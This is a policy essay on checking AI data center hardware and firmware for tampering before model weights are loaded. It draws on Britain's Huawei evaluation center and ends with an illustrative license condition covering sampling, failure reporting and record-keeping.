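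NIST's voluntary draft on AI data centers sets no supply-chain rules. In it, Guo and Tomlinson warn that intense demand has left the AI hardware supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. They also say AI data centers lack established security standards.

Export licenses mostly aim to control who can use the chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The closest precedent for a hardware check is the policy on selling NVIDIA's H200 to China that the Commerce Department adopted in January 2026. One condition was that an independent US laboratory test the chips first. The laboratory confirms the chips' technical capabilities and does not check for tampering, but the requirement shows that a license can make the sale of accelerators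 depend on a laboratory's findings.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three state laws specifies how a company should check its servers, although an auditor in Illinois could ask about this.

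The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including NVIDIA, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Public accounts of the accord don't mention hardware integrity. If the new standards covered it, NVIDIA's auditor could examine how the company protects its signing keys, which no customer can do.

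European law gives manufacturers more duties. From December 11, 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require most products with digital components to protect their firmware against unauthorized changes, and will require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities after the sale. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the NIS2 directive, cloud and data center companies must manage the risks from their direct suppliers. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes a new specification from the European standards body ETSI for the platforms that run AI. An operator could meet its duties under these laws in many ways, and none of the laws sets out an inspection that a cluster must pass before it is switched on.

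In Britain, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets ministers restrict a particular vendor's equipment in phone networks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, extends the country's cyber security rules to large data centers and critical suppliers. Neither sets up inspections of AI hardware, but Britain has inspected another kind of equipment for years.

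### Britain's Huawei evaluation center

Huawei's evaluation center opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. It looked for security problems in the Huawei equipment that British phone companies used. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes how Huawei and the government shared control of the center. A Huawei subsidiary owned it, but its 39 staff generally needed the same clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products to examine. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year that the center could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

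The arrangement gave reviewers access to Huawei's source code, the human-readable form of its programs. In 2019 they completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of larger installations, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020). They found serious flaws, including default passwords and weak cryptography, which the NCSC attributed to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state.

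Reviewing source code helps only if the equipment runs that code. A compiler translates source code into the binary that the machine runs. Compiling the same source twice can produce different binaries, because the compiler may insert the date or a folder name. The hashes then differ, and a harmless difference can look like a backdoor. To prevent this, the maker can use a repeatable build, which fixes the compiler version, settings and dates so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same binary. Reviewers can then compile the code they have read and compare the hash of the resulting binary with that of the installed firmware.

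The NCSC wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product in Britain, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. But in 2019 the oversight board still could not confirm that the code under review matched the code in the equipment. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* points out that Huawei could have shown the reviewers a clean version and shipped one with a backdoor.

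By the time of the 2020 report, the center had matched source code to firmware for eight product builds. The NCSC was still not satisfied, because each match had been a special project rather than a normal result of Huawei's build process. Huawei supplied eight matching builds in 2020 and promised that all official releases of its network products sold in Britain would match from that December, ten years after the center opened.

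In 2019 the center had extra work because it had to analyze five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four phone companies. AI servers could create the same problem, because server makers adapt firmware to their own models. A license should therefore encourage makers to ship one common release, for example by charging them for the review of each variant.

Finding flaws did not guarantee good or prompt repairs. When Huawei fixed critical vulnerabilities in its fixed-line equipment, it introduced another major problem. Many of its circuit boards also ran an old operating system that was about to lose its normal support. Work to replace it in the networks did not begin until 18 months after the NCSC had identified the problem. Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected boards by the end of 2019, and they dealt with another 35 percent in 2020.

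Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* argued that finding these problems showed that the system worked. The oversight board said much the same a year later, but the NCSC would still give only limited assurance about the equipment. These positions are compatible because the center gave Britain a good understanding of what was wrong with its networks but could not improve Huawei's engineering.

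American sanctions then led Huawei to begin replacing American components, and the center expected to need much more hardware analysis to have the same confidence in the redesigned products. In July 2020 the NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying certain products because it doubted that it could still assess them well enough. The government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. A similar problem would arise under an AI license whenever a chipmaker changed suppliers, since the earlier evidence would apply only to the old design.

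### Operator, private laboratory or government laboratory

| | Operator | Accredited private laboratory | Government laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Immediate access to every machine | Can serve many operators and share expensive equipment | Has secret intelligence about attacks and no customers to please |
| Main weakness | Could lose its license by reporting a failure | May depend on the companies it judges | May have too few staff, or want to keep a flaw secret |
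| Best suited to | Attestation and photographs of every tray | Firmware reviews and laboratory samples | The hardest examinations and checks on the private laboratories |

Operators have to do most of the routine work, because no outside body could collect hundreds of thousands of firmware reports without their help. But they shouldn't be the only judge of the results, since an operator with an idle cluster loses millions of dollars a day and has a strong reason to explain away a mismatch.

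Private laboratories can work faster than the Banbury center did. GSMA (2025), the trade association of mobile phone companies, published the results of an audit that the security firm atsec conducted at Huawei's base in Shenzhen from April 22 to 29, 2025. The auditors covered several product lines, including 5G base stations, and marked Huawei compliant on source code review and automated builds, among other points. This may reflect real improvement since 2020. However, atsec examined how Huawei develops its products, while the Banbury center had the harder task of checking whether particular equipment ran the code that its reviewers had read.

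A mixed system already exists for encryption equipment. Under the FIPS 140-3 standard, which the SL5 draft requires for links between buildings, accredited private laboratories test the products, and government officials in the United States and Canada decide whether to certify them. Companies have at times waited more than a year for a certificate, long enough for NVIDIA to release a new generation of accelerators.

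A government laboratory has conflicts of interest too. The British center normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. It could delay giving Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance so that Britain could protect itself first, and did so in 2019. The delay was defensible, but a spy agency might also want to keep a flaw secret so it could use it in its own operations. The NSA has tampered with shipments, so foreign chipmakers might refuse to send it their designs. A civilian agency such as NIST would be a better choice to run the laboratory, with intelligence agencies advising on threats.

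The checker should take samples directly from the operator's delivery, because samples supplied by the maker may arrive late or be specially prepared. In 2020 Huawei was late with six of the nine hardware deliveries that the Banbury center requested. The HCSEC Oversight Board said the delays did no harm. It was more worried about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the center examined. A license should guarantee that freedom. The agency should also assign the private laboratory and collect its fee from the operator, so that a strict laboratory doesn't lose customers.

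### An illustrative license condition

The following wording is illustrative and does not come from any law or standard. The numbers assume a delivery of 100,000 accelerators in 25,000 trays.

**Scope**

> This condition applies to any operator with 10,000 or more data center accelerators on connected networks. It covers every part that runs firmware or handles unencrypted model weights.

Cloud companies just above the limit would object to meeting the same rules as much richer competitors. Makers of power and cooling controllers might object to being included at all. There is a good case for a limit, because the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats data centers for training frontier models as a distinct class, with an unprecedented concentration of value. But the agency would have to revise the limit regularly, since 10,000 new accelerators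 can do far more than 10,000 old ones.

**Evidence**

Before loading model weights, the operator gives the checker a signed component list and a custody record for each server, and a signed firmware report from every part that can produce one. The checker supplies the random numbers for these reports. The operator also lists the parts that cannot produce a report and the known firmware flaws that have not been fixed.

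NVIDIA and the server makers would object to revealing their suppliers, so the checker could keep the component lists confidential and tell the operator only about mismatches. Operators of isolated clusters would not want an outside computer connected to their network, but their staff could carry the random numbers in and the reports out on a drive.

**Sampling**

The operator photographs and X-rays every tray, or the maker does so under the checker's supervision. The checker chooses 300 trays at random and reads their firmware memory chips directly. A laboratory examines the security circuits of one accelerator made from each set of masks.

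If 1 percent of a large operator's trays have been altered, reading 300 trays gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the altered ones, and takes 150 hours at half an hour per tray. An operator with only 2,500 trays would need to read about 280 for the same chance, which is 11 percent of its trays, compared with 1.2 percent for the larger operator. Smaller operators could fairly ask to share results with others whose trays came from the same production batch.

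NVIDIA and TSMC would probably oppose the laboratory examination most, because the laboratory would need part of the chip's layout. One examination could serve every buyer of chips made from the same masks, so a single laboratory under NVIDIA's supervision might be enough.

**Failures**

A part that fails a check stays disconnected until a signed manifest accounts for the result or a laboratory explains it. The operator reports any unexplained failure to the agency within 72 hours. The agency informs the maker and other affected operators, but may wait up to 90 days for reasons of national security. The operator faces no penalty for reporting a failure but can lose its license for hiding one.

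Makers would worry that a false alarm could damage their reputation before anyone had explained it. Intelligence agencies might want to wait longer than 90 days. Other operators would object to any delay because they might be running the same bad part.

**Repairs and updates**

A repaired or replacement part passes the same checks before it goes into the cluster. The operator collects new signed reports after each firmware update. The operator may install an urgent security fix immediately, but the maker submits that fix for independent review within 90 days.

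Maintenance staff would object to the extra work. If 5 percent of the trays need repair each year, staff would have to recheck 1,250 trays, or three to four a day, which would take about half an hour of X-ray time daily. Makers would object to paying for reviews of so many updates, but Huawei's faulty repair shows why a fix also needs checking.

**Records**

The operator keeps all reports, photographs and custody records while the hardware is in service and for five years afterwards. Every day, it sends the agency a hash of the complete records.

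The hash would let the agency detect later changes to the records without holding a copy. The operator's security staff might still object to keeping the records, because a spy could use them to find machines with outdated firmware. The records therefore need nearly as much protection as the model weights. Investigators would prefer to have their own copy, since otherwise they would have to visit the site to read the records.

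**Decision**

> The agency has 14 days from receiving the complete evidence to object. If it does not, the operator may load the weights.

Operators would complain that the agency could pause the 14-day review by calling the evidence incomplete, so the agency should have to name every missing item at once. The review need not delay the cluster if the operator submits its evidence at the start of burn-in. Security officials would say that two weeks is too short for a cluster that a foreign state may have targeted. Their concern would be justified if the agency were short of staff, because clusters would then enter service without anyone having read the evidence.
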